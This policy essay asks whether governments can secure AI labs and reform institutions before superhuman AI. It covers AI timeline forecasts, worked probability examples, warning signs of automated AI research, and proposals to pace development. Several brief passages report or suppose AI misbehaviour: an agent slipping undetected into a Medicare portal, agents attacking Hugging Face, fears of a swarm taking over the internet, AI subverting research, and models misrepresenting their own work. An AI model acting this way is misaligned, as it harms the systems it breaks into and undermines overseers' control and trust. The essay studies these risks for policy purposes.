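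Secrecy may hide successes. The NSA might have tested several unreleased models by November and privately warned the owners of vulnerable networks. A classified programme can also fail for years without embarrassing anyone, as the Manhattan Project's security office did. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should not have to accept claims about AI without evidence that others can verify.

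### Europe, Britain, China and the American states

The European Union already had more law in place. Its AI Act took more than three years to get from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024. Duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. European officials therefore did not need to ask for a new law first when Mythos appeared. A code of practice under the Act calls for developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days. But in July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" uses, such as AI in hiring or critical infrastructure, to December 2027 and August 2028.

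Britain had no comparable law, but it already had people who could test models. It had set up its AI Security Institute, under an earlier name, in 2023, which is how its intelligence services got access to Mythos in April. The arrangement depends on the goodwill of foreign companies, but it is the clearest case in 2026 of a government responding quickly because it had already done the slow work of hiring and building relationships.

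China has the strictest reporting deadline of the four. Since November 2025, its rules have required companies that run computer networks to report serious cyber incidents, generally within four hours, or within one hour for critical infrastructure. If a Chinese company followed those rules, its government would not wait three months to hear about a serious break-in. But outsiders can't easily check whether companies comply, and an agent slipping quietly into a system might not count as a serious incident.

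American states have passed laws while Congress has not, but the requirements often take effect long after a governor signs them. New York's law on frontier models, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. Illinois requires audits only from 2028. California's law took effect sooner, in January 2026, three months after it was signed. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but it defines these mostly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so the Medicare case would probably not have qualified if it had happened in California.

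A long lead time lets companies hire auditors and set up procedures, and lets the state train staff. It would be reasonable for a technology that changed slowly.

### How much did AI improve in the meantime?

The UK's AI Security Institute tracks how quickly AI gets better at hacking. One common measure is the length of task a model can complete reliably, based on how long a skilled person would need. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, the institute reported that the length of software tasks AI completes 80% of the time was doubling about every 4.2 months. On the institute's own hacking tasks, the newest models were ahead of the earlier trend.

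A delay can be converted into doublings by dividing it by 4.2 months. If the trend held, the tasks that AI could complete would grow as follows:

| Delay | Length | Growth in task length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos to the June order | 56 days | 1.4 times |
| Agent's entry to the Medicare portal until the government knew | About 3 months | 1.6 times |
| Mythos to the testing framework | 116 days | 1.9 times |
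| Average Top Secret clearance for a company employee | 243 days | 3.7 times |
| Mythos to the Super Intelligence Force's report | 300 days | 5 times |
| Securing a project of 200 people in borrowed rooms | 20 months | 27 times |

A model that can complete tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous, since real networks have defenders and most test tasks do not. The trend could also slow, so the last row is the least reliable. But the figures show how the framework could be finished on time and still be out of date. The agencies wrote it in 60 days, which is fast for a government, but by then the best models could probably handle tasks nearly twice as long as when Anthropic announced Mythos. A fixed threshold would still apply, because better models would cross it, but a list of trusted partners or a repair schedule designed for the flaws found in April would need constant revision.

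### A test with easier conditions

None of this tests how governments would respond to superhuman AI. The alarm over Mythos was mainly about hacking, and people could still understand what the model did, check its findings and repair the flaws. Its developer announced it, kept it from the public and offered it to defenders first. Officials could spend eight weeks arguing about the wording of an order without much obvious harm. With superhuman AI, the first developer might say nothing, the new abilities might cover hacking, biology and weapons research at once, and a better model might arrive before officials had finished testing the last one.

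Governments might also move faster if the danger were clearer. In 2026 no AI agent caused a disaster on the scale of the September 11 attacks, and many officials were at least as worried about falling behind China. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". A president who believed that a hostile superhuman system was months away could use emergency powers, spend billions and move staff overnight. The government would still need cleared people, accredited rooms and tested software, and as of December 2026 it had not shown that it had enough of any of these.

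## What does uncertainty about dates do to the argument?

The whistleblower guide calls superhuman AI by 2027 unlikely and says that arrival by 2030 would give American intelligence agencies enough time to adapt. Even if both judgements are right, the agencies could run out of time, because superhuman AI might arrive in 2028 or 2029. To know its chances, a government has to estimate the probability that superhuman AI will arrive after its reform starts working.

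Two officials could both give 2030 as their median estimate for superhuman AI and still disagree about whether governments have time to adapt. Suppose a reform would be ready at the end of 2028. One official thinks superhuman AI before then is almost impossible, while the other gives it a one-in-three chance. The first can accept that schedule, but the second should look for a faster reform.

Forecasters can also pick different years from the same spread of dates. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo had already moved his median for the intelligence explosion to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The scenario kept 2027 partly because he still considered it the most likely year. A median has half the probability on each side, and it often falls later than the most likely year because AI could arrive decades after that year but can't arrive before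 today. Other team members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. The post suggested reading the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed, so a government that treated it as the team's middle forecast would have planned for faster progress than the team expected.

### The newest forecasts

On 5 November 2026 METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

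The AI Futures Project then shortened its forecasts. All its forecasters now think a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which could take over AI research, will probably arrive in 2027, according to an update the blogger thezvi quotes in *Quickly, There's No Time*. This assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, had previously expected the AI researcher around 2030. The forecasters put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

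The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting other events), reports far later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median forecast for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the experts' median estimate of the chance of that was 80%. Together, the experts' two figures imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so their median date would be later without the assumption.

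Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has questions about two kinds of general AI. The less demanding kind must be a single system that can pass a text-based Turing test, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. The more demanding kind must pass a longer Turing test and be able to assemble a complicated model car.

A single person's forecast can be just as spread out. *My AI Opinions*, an Astral Codex Ten post by someone who worked on *AI 2027*, gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 25% chance that it comes after 2045.

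| Forecaster | What has to arrive | Forecast | Main condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can take over AI research | Probably in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 | None |
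| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI, including the model car | October 2032 | None |
| Astral Codex Ten | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 (superforecasters) or 2050 (experts) | Arrival before 2100 |

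None of these forecasts gives a date for superhuman AI, so a government has to add an interval to each of them.

### Why the dates differ by decades

Part of the gap comes from definitions. An AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs might still be a poor judge or diplomat, and under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition a single such occupation could delay the date for years. Its question also depends on most of the panel agreeing that AGI exists, which may take a while. On Metaculus, an AI that outperformed every analyst in an intelligence agency would still not meet the harder question's criteria if it couldn't assemble the car.

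The forecasts were also made at different times. The Institute questioned its panel in April and May, and the Metaculus dates come from July, so neither could reflect METR's November findings. But new evidence can't explain most of the difference. In April the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) already gave mid-2028 as Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

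The deeper disagreement is about whether AI will keep speeding up AI research. People who expect this feedback loop to strengthen can extend recent trends to very capable AI within a few years, while those who expect a shortage of chips, data or good judgement to stall it will look at how slowly most technologies have advanced. Astral Codex Ten says it doesn't know how fast the loop will run and doubts that anyone else does. Chan and colleagues' September paper is closer to the early forecasts. It cites tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

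Neither the forecasters who expect early dates nor those who expect late ones have a record that justifies ignoring the other group. The Forecasting Research Institute has reported that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The AI Futures Project has often revised its forecasts. In December 2025 its *AI Futures Model* (2025) dated the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In April the group moved its forecasts earlier, in August slightly earlier again, and in November much earlier. Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to the kind of acceleration that has since appeared.

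A government that redesigned a four-year reform after each of these updates would never finish it. It would do better to choose a reform that makes sense across the whole range of dates, as thezvi also recommends. The blogger puts the chance that an AI able to take over AI research arrives in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than that or if it fails when AI takes longer.

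Early dates deserve attention even from a government that mostly doubts them. Suppose it gives equal weight to the AI Futures Project and to forecasters who consider white-collar AI before 2028 practically impossible. If it takes 50%, the middle of the project's range, as the project's forecast, its own estimate is about 25%.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented to show how a spread of possible dates changes the answer. Human-level AI arrives in one, four or ten years. The interval before superhuman AI is short if human-level AI arrives early and long if it arrives late. A government is considering a reform that takes four years.

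| Human-level AI arrives | Probability | Interval | Superhuman AI arrives | Reform begun now (ready in year 4) | Reform begun when human-level AI arrives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year 1 | 25% | 0.5 years | Year 1.5 | Too late | Ready in year 5, too late |
| Year 4 | 45% | 1.5 years | Year 5.5 | In time | Ready in year 8, too late |
| Year 10 | 30% | 5 years | Year 15 | In time | Ready in year 14, in time |

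If the government begins now, the reform has a 75% chance (45% + 30%) of being finished in time. If it waits for human-level AI, the chance is 30%. A legal change that takes about ten weeks (0.2 years) is finished in time in every case, even if the government waits, because the shortest interval is six months.

Averages would mislead the government here. A reform begun now fails in a quarter of cases, even though superhuman AI arrives after 7.35 years on average, over three years more than the reform needs. A two-year reform fits between human-level and superhuman AI only 30% of the time, even though the average interval is 2.3 years. The average is that high because the rare five-year interval raises it.

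If the reform is meant to protect model weights, it has to work before human-level AI exists. A four-year security programme begun now would have a 75% chance of meeting that deadline, but in the middle case it would finish in the same year that human-level AI arrived. A delay of a few months would cut the chance to 30%, and a programme begun when human-level AI arrived would always be too late.

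### Do early arrival and a short interval go together?

The example links early arrival to a short interval. Without that link, each interval has the same probability whatever the arrival date (25% for six months, 45% for 18 months and 30% for five years), and a four-year reform begun now has an 82.5% chance of finishing in time. The extra 7.5 points come from a case that the link ruled out, in which human-level AI arrives in a year (25%) but superhuman AI takes another five (30%).

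A government that waits still has a 30% chance of adapting in time, since that chance depends only on how often the interval is long enough. It wouldn't improve even if the link were completely reversed, so that the earliest arrivals were always followed by the longest intervals.

| When a four-year reform begins | Early arrival goes with a short interval | No link | Early arrival goes with a long interval |
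| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Now | 75% | 82.5% | 100% |
| A year from now | 75% | 71.25% | 100% |
| When human-level AI arrives | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Removing the link doesn't always help a government that starts early. If it delays the reform by a year, the 82.5% falls to 71.25%, because human-level AI might arrive in year 4 and superhuman AI only six months later.

One reason to expect the link is that the same things could determine both how soon human-level AI arrives and how long the interval after it lasts. If AI is very good at improving AI, it will help bring human-level AI forward and then shorten the interval. If a shortage of computing power for experiments delays human-level AI, the shortage will probably continue afterwards. According to a discussion on the AI Futures Project's blog, computing power and the research workforce grow more slowly in later years of its model, so progress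 tends to be slower if human-level AI arrives late. Astral Codex Ten predicts a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028, which would slow later AI research.

But late arrival could also make the interval shorter. If human-level AI takes ten years because researchers lack one important idea, companies may have built many more data centres by the time researchers find it. Those companies could then run a far larger automated workforce from the first day than they could have in 2027. Early arrival could likewise be followed by a long interval if AI learned to do AI research but took years to master work whose results are slow to judge.

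An earlier arrival can also go with a longer interval. Definitions alone can create this link, since a lenient definition of human-level AI puts its arrival earlier and leaves more time before superhuman AI. Governments could also create it, because a frighteningly early arrival might persuade them to slow development.

The link seems more likely than not, because the shared causes already affect AI research, while the missing idea is hypothetical. A cautious planner would use the 75% figure. Which figure the planner uses matters much less than whether the reform starts now, which adds 45 points with the link and 52.5 without it.

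### What a warning sign can add

Instead of starting every reform now, a government could wait for evidence that human-level AI is close. This works only if the evidence appears early enough to complete the reforms before superhuman AI arrives. For a reform that takes four years, the evidence must appear at least four years before superhuman AI, which may be well before human-level AI.

Suppose that in the invented example a perfectly reliable sign appears two years before human-level AI. If human-level AI is only a year away, the sign has already appeared and the government begins today.

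| Adaptation time | Begin when human-level AI arrives | Begin at the sign | Begin now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 years | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 years | 30% | 75% | 75% |
| 4 years | 30% | 30% | 75% |

The sign is extremely useful for the two-year reform but worthless for the four-year reform, because in the middle case the government begins in year 2, finishes in year 6 and is six months late. If the sign came three years before human-level AI instead of two, the four-year reform would finish in year 5 and the figure would rise to 75%. A government therefore needs to know roughly how long its reforms take before it can tell whether an indicator is worth watching.

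Real signs are also imperfect. Suppose the three-year sign appeared in only 80% of the middle cases, and otherwise the government noticed nothing until human-level AI arrived. The probability of finishing in time would then be 66%.

### Which signs come early enough?

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and what follows from it. Some test what AI could do, such as how well it performs research tasks or how it compares with people in controlled trials. Others describe what happens inside a company, including how many researchers it has, how they spend their time, how the company divides its computing power, and what share of its research budget it spends on machines rather than people.

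Test scores are likely to rise before the number of human researchers falls, since an AI has to be able to do a task before a company can hand it over. But high scores are weaker evidence, because success on a well-defined test often fails to carry over to real work. A fall in the number of human researchers would be much stronger evidence, but by the time a company no longer needed them, research might already be speeding up sharply. Officials could begin reforms that take years when test scores rise, and wait for the stronger evidence before issuing emergency orders, which take weeks.

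The measures are meant to work together. If a company used AI for more of its important decisions while reviewers found more defects in AI's work, this would be more worrying than either change alone. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* also suggests tracking attempts by AI systems to subvert the research they work on. This tracking would warn governments of a loss of control even if the pace of progress stayed the same.

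METR's November report shows how late such evidence can be. The acceleration it describes began around October 2025, and the public learned of METR's estimate 13 months later. Some delay is unavoidable, since a couple of unusually good models can look like a trend. But according to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, people outside Anthropic who looked only at its public models could still argue that progress had jumped once in the spring and otherwise kept its old pace. Unreleased models made that argument much harder to sustain. METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

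Whether the report came in time depends on which forecast is right. If AI can automate all white-collar work before 2028, a government that acted on the day of publication had less than 14 months. That is enough time to issue an executive order, but not to secure even a 200-person project in borrowed rooms, which might take 20 months. If the October 2032 forecast for the harder Metaculus question is right, the government had about 71 months. The median reform in the historical sample took at least 58 months after the legal act, which would leave at most about a year to pass the law. If the Forecasting Research Institute's experts are right, the government had more than two decades.

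### False alarms

A false alarm would waste money and might lead officials to ignore the next warning, though it wouldn't make a reform late. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the best-known signs are false alarms of this kind. Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, whereas real research is messier. According to Naam, new data from inside OpenAI and Google show that the tasks AI can complete in real work are much shorter than the charts imply. The length of the tasks that AI completed 80% of the time at OpenAI also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's benchmark predicts.

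Naam and METR could both be right. Naam uses little, if any, data from Anthropic, because the company had not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's, while METR studied only Anthropic. AI research might be accelerating more at one company than at another. METR's estimate of the pace also relies on benchmark scores, which Naam distrusts, and those scores might be rising faster than the models' usefulness.

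Staff surveys are even easier to misread. Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model reported, on average, being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express. Yet the company's benchmark scores were rising only about twice as fast as before. Either the employees exaggerated, or they became much faster at work that wasn't limiting progress. An official who saw only the survey would think an intelligence explosion was well under way.

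Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes METR researcher Ajeya Cotra as saying that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. The article also says the most extreme forecasts remain outliers, and most people in the AI safety community expect such dangers in a few years rather than a few months.

A warning is most useful if everyone knows beforehand what will trigger it. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on how much of their research AI does, but neither has proposed a level at which these figures would trigger limits, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). Anthropic's safety policy does contain a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". After reading METR's report, Cotra thought the company appeared to have crossed it, but Anthropic's co-founder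 Sam McCandlish said only that the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood. A government without its own threshold could spend months arguing about whether AI research had accelerated enough to justify action.

### Data that only developers hold

Chan and colleagues say outsiders would need to know how a company divides its research spending between people, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI researchers to estimate whether the loop can sustain itself. METR obtained unusual access to such information and saw no significant bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. However, Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report, and readers cannot check METR's finding because the analysis of bottlenecks is among the missing parts.

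McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to verify. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is serious, because a published warning that showed competitors how to accelerate would bring forward the deadline it warned about. But redacting the details also lets the company decide which parts of the warning the public can see, and METR depends on the company's cooperation for its access.

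*Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with figures combined across the industry. Combined figures would protect each company's secrets, but they could hide a sharp acceleration at one company. If one of four equally large developers doubled its pace and the other three didn't change, the average would rise by only 25%, though that developer might be the one about to build superhuman AI. Officials would need each developer's figures separately, and would then hold the roadmap that McCandlish wants to keep from competitors. They would have to protect it from foreign spies, so the receiving agency would need cleared staff and secure computers before the first report arrived.

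## How could governments gain time, and at what cost?

A government can gain time by starting its reforms sooner, by using AI to finish them sooner, or by slowing AI development to push back the deadline. Each option affects how well the others work, though supporters usually argue for them separately.

### The case for locking down the laboratories

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for an early start in his June 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. As a researcher at OpenAI, he had written an internal memo criticising the company's security, and OpenAI had fired him, allegedly for leaking sensitive information. He thought companies might build human-level AI within three or four years and were guarding it no better than an ordinary start-up guards its software.

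Aschenbrenner set different deadlines for protecting model weights and training methods. The weights of a 2024 model were of little use to a spy who did not know how to build the next one. But if a country stole the weights of a model that could automate AI research just before an intelligence explosion, it could start its own at once, however far behind it had been. Protecting such weights would probably take years, since engineers would have to invent new hardware protections, redesign data centres, and test and repair the systems several times. Training methods needed protection straight away, because companies were already working out the ideas behind the first human-level model. He estimated that keeping these ideas secret could be worth as much to the United States as having ten to a hundred times more computing power.

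Aschenbrenner argued that a government that waited until human-level AI was close would have two bad options. It could let the work continue, and China would probably steal the result, or it could stop the work until security was ready and perhaps lose its lead. He did not think companies could solve this alone. An unnamed security expert told him that China could probably still steal the weights after a private crash programme on security, if it made the theft its first priority. Aschenbrenner therefore wanted government help with isolated data centres, secure rooms for all research staff, intense vetting, constant monitoring and regular break-in tests by the NSA. Researchers would also have less freedom to leave.

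Gladstone made a similar case ten months later in *America's Superintelligence Project*. It argued that if Silicon Valley's expectations were right, the United States might have to start building a fully secure one-gigawatt data centre within months. Gladstone expected officials to realise suddenly that a national project was needed, and then to wish they had had more time to plan it. It also pointed out that American agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies, while Chinese agencies face no such restriction. The Chinese government might therefore know more about OpenAI's latest advances than the American government does.

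Aschenbrenner predicted that American laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, and outsiders cannot tell whether he was right. He had expected American companies to be years ahead if they kept their secrets. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said their lead over Chinese models was rarely more than 6 to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Leaks could explain such a short lead, but so could skilled Chinese engineers training their models on the answers of American ones.

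### What a lockdown would cost

Strict security slows research, because people wait for approvals and cannot talk freely to colleagues. Aschenbrenner argues that a country is better off working at 90% of its speed and keeping its secrets than working at full speed and giving everything away. A company that accepted the slowdown alone might lose to its competitors, so he wants every laboratory to accept it. The slowdown is also partly a benefit for a government that is short of time. If human-level AI were 24 months away at full speed, it would be almost 27 months away at 90%.

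The loss of foreign researchers is harder to dismiss. The imaginary developer with 3,000 staff had to remove 650 of them from its secret programme. Some would look for work elsewhere, possibly in China, taking what they knew with them. Gladstone regards foreign staff as a serious espionage risk, but it also says that Chinese intelligence exploits the family and financial ties of American citizens. A citizenship rule would therefore exclude many researchers and still leave some of the danger. Aschenbrenner thinks that perhaps only dozens of people at a laboratory need to know the important details of any one breakthrough. If so, a company could protect those details without adopting his proposal to put its whole research staff in secure rooms.

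In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing undefined national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Fortune (2026) reported that the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, were unavailable to anyone for several weeks. The order took effect quickly, but it shut out American and allied defenders along with the foreign spies it may have been meant for.

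Secrecy also removes people who might notice a mistake. The June executive order on AI gave the government the job of both setting the standard for dangerous models and deciding which models meet it. A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* criticises this because no outsider with technical expertise can catch errors. It suggests that federally funded research centres assess the standards instead. A locked-down laboratory could similarly admit cleared outsiders, who could warn officials but not the public. An employee who warned the public would risk prosecution for revealing state secrets.

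Concentrated power seems to me the wrong thing to treat as a side issue.

A government that alone controlled superhuman AI could escape the checks that now restrain it. Chan and colleagues point out that these checks work only while nobody can vastly out-think and outmanoeuvre everyone else. A leader who had automated much of the state would also need fewer people's cooperation to seize or keep power.

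Gladstone accepts this danger and proposes oversight modelled on the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person or group could use the technology unchecked. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) examines a similar American takeover of AI development and proposes seven features to make it safer. Legislators can design such checks more easily before anyone has the power than afterwards. But the nuclear chain of command is a poor model, because an American president can order a launch alone. Launch decisions are also rare, whereas officials might use a superhuman AI every hour. Chan and colleagues suggest more continuous limits, such as requiring government AI to follow the law, publishing important information about it, and giving the other branches of government AI tools to check the executive.

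The objection is strongest against putting all AI research under one command and much weaker against protecting the weights of a few models, because a government can help protect weights while several companies continue to compete.

### Preparations that can be reversed

A government that doubts the early forecasts can choose preparations that it would not regret if those forecasts turned out wrong. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, written for the Institute for Progress, an American policy organisation, give five criteria for such "low-regret" measures:

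- They restrict only development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- They barely slow the spread of existing AI, and preferably speed it up.
- They cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its dangers never arrive.
- They do not put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
- They do not create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse.

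A full lockdown fails the third criterion. If superhuman AI is decades away, the country will have driven out researchers and slowed its industry for little benefit, and it may not get those researchers back. A lockdown would probably fail the fifth criterion as well.

Clearing key staff in advance works much better. If one company put forward 200 people, they would add about 7% to the 3,000 Top Secret cases awaiting a decision in March 2026. The researchers could continue their ordinary work, and the government could let the clearances lapse if it never needed them. The company would need some classified work first, since the government does not normally clear people just in case, but a small testing contract might be enough.

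Officials could also draft the contracts, secrecy guides and emergency orders now, which would take little more than lawyers' time. But drafts cannot give the president new legal powers, so Congress would have to pass a standby law for private research. To make misuse harder, Congress could set the conditions for using the law in advance and make the powers expire unless renewed.

Secure sites are the most expensive part, but starting on them early also saves the most time, because construction and accreditation took up most of the imaginary developer's schedule. If AI companies never needed the secure offices, other classified projects could use them. A secure data centre is a riskier investment, though its owner could rent it to commercial customers in the meantime. Fist and colleagues recommend a smaller first step: the Pentagon, intelligence agencies and the government's AI testing centre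 would agree on guidelines for protecting model weights and try them out in a government facility. Engineers could then find out which protections work before any company had to move to a secure site.

Exercises are cheap and easy to stop. Chan and colleagues recommend war games about an intelligence explosion, and emergency plans for scenarios such as a loss of control. The AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* warns that some policies that look excellent at first fail when people trace their effects through a scenario. An exercise might show, for example, that nobody on duty at the weekend has the authority to isolate a data centre. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* reports that its researchers have repeatedly found that governments must develop the tools and plans for an AI crisis long before it starts.

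A 200-person project in borrowed rooms needs about 20 months from the decision. If the government had already agreed terms, cleared the company and its staff, and authorised the computers, only the six months for finding early faults would remain, and exercises might shorten that period too.

Reversible preparation protects nothing until somebody activates it. If a spy learns a training method this year, activating stronger protections later will not undo the theft. Companies therefore need better ordinary security in the meantime, and Aschenbrenner thinks much of it would be easy to achieve. He cites trading firms that keep their strategies secret even though an employee could reveal the essentials in an hour's conversation. Copying their habits would not stop a determined foreign state, but it would be worth doing no matter when superhuman AI arrives.

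### Using AI to reform faster

In *The AI Adoption Gap* (Forethought, 2025), Vaintrob argues that the US government is falling behind the private sector in using AI. Private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI. Use within the government was also uneven, with the Defense Department accounting for 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts. These figures are from before April 2025, but the pattern was similar a year later, when the NSA got access to Mythos before the civilian cyber agency did.

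Vaintrob attributes government agencies' slow adoption of AI to a shortage of technical staff, complicated purchasing rules, old computers, scattered data and legal requirements. Officials also gain little if a new tool works and may be blamed if it fails. Most of these causes will persist, while companies that use AI well will earn money and experience that help them use it better. Even a constant delay becomes more serious as AI progress speeds up, because an agency misses more progress in the same time.

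Closing the gap could shorten a security reform, though AI would help with some steps far more than others.

| Step | What AI could speed up | What would still take time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agree terms | Drafting and comparing contracts | Settling conflicts of interest |
| Define what is secret | Sorting documents and drafting a guide | Deciding how much secrecy is worth its cost |
| Clear the staff | Checking records and summarising cases | Interviews and doubtful cases |
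| Build secure offices | Design and scheduling | Construction |
| Accredit the offices | Paperwork | Physical inspection |
| Authorise the computers | Testing and documentation | Waiting for other offices to approve |
| Find and fix early faults | Searching code and access logs | Changing people's habits |

Suppose, for illustration, that AI halves the time it takes to define what is secret and to find early faults, cuts the time to authorise computers from two months to two weeks, and lets vetting meet the official target of 75 days. The imaginary company would then finish after 32 to 38 months instead of 38 to 44, and the 200-person project in borrowed rooms would finish after 11 months instead of about 20. AI saves a much larger share of the time when the buildings already exist, so a government that wants to rely on AI to save time later has to start building first.

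There is little evidence for such time savings. The vetting agency reports that AI has sped up parts of background checks, but it has not shown that the average applicant gets a clearance much sooner. Vaintrob does not measure how much time AI would save in any particular reform.

### The danger of adopting AI in a hurry

A security agency that adopts poorly tested AI could end up less secure. A system that helps decide security clearances would need access to intimate details about many people. Anyone who tampered with it might get a spy approved, and its files would be an attractive target, as the theft of vetting records revealed in 2015 showed. The system might also make mistakes without tampering, since current models sometimes misrepresent their own work.

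Vaintrob agrees that the danger is real but thinks delay makes it worse. If agencies adopt AI slowly now, pressure will build until a crisis, when they will cut corners on testing and security. By then the models will be more capable, and therefore more dangerous to use without good controls, and fewer companies may be selling them. Gradual adoption gives an agency time to train staff, start with low-risk tasks and learn from small failures.

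Vaintrob also suggests standby teams of outside AI experts who could move into government quickly. They would need security clearances before a crisis, or they would spend much of it waiting for them. They might also have divided loyalties. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a report that Anthropic placed half a dozen engineers with the NSA for offensive cyber operations. Such an arrangement gives an agency skills it could take years to develop, but also makes it dependent on a company whose models it has to judge. Vaintrob warns that AI companies could use their position as suppliers to evade oversight.

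Her case for gradual adoption is convincing if agencies have years to learn. If human-level AI arrives in 2027, almost any adoption will be hurried. Agencies would then do better to use AI for tasks whose results people can check quickly, such as finding software flaws, than for deciding whom to trust.

### What the letter and Amodei ask for

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical tools and institutions for deliberately controlling the speed of automated AI development. They wanted the ability to slow down later and did not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reported that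 OpenAI endorsed the idea that the world might one day need this ability, and argued that without groundwork in advance, it would be too late to coordinate, or coordination would be possible only by much worse means.

Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that companies should slow the rate at which they improve their models, for two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

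- Frontier developers give independent evaluators the same kind of continuing access as employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

He wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to work on alignment, which means making AI reliably do what people intend. Governments could also use that time to reform their security institutions, though he was not estimating how long they would need.

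On 30 November he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a possible law. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, the law would require companies to assess risks before training advanced models or using them internally, and would let the authorities block models that failed safety tests. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

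Anthropic is testing a shorter wait of 14 days after training a model. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve alignment and the protection of its weights. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, is moving more than 100 others, and now requires tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Six weeks is less than the 64 days that American officials take on average to authorise one classified computer system.

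### How much time would a slowdown give?

Two extra years would be enough for the 200-person project in borrowed rooms. They would cover a little over half of the 38 to 44 months that the imaginary company needs. Past reforms took a median of at least 58 months after the legal act, and two years would cover about two fifths of that. Since the two years would add to whatever time governments already have, a reform that would otherwise be a year late could finish in time, but one that nobody had started could not.

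A slowdown may have to last much longer than the time it gains. If companies halve the pace of progress for four years, they gain only two years. A complete stop gains a month for every month it lasts, but Amodei rejects a stop as neither feasible nor desirable.

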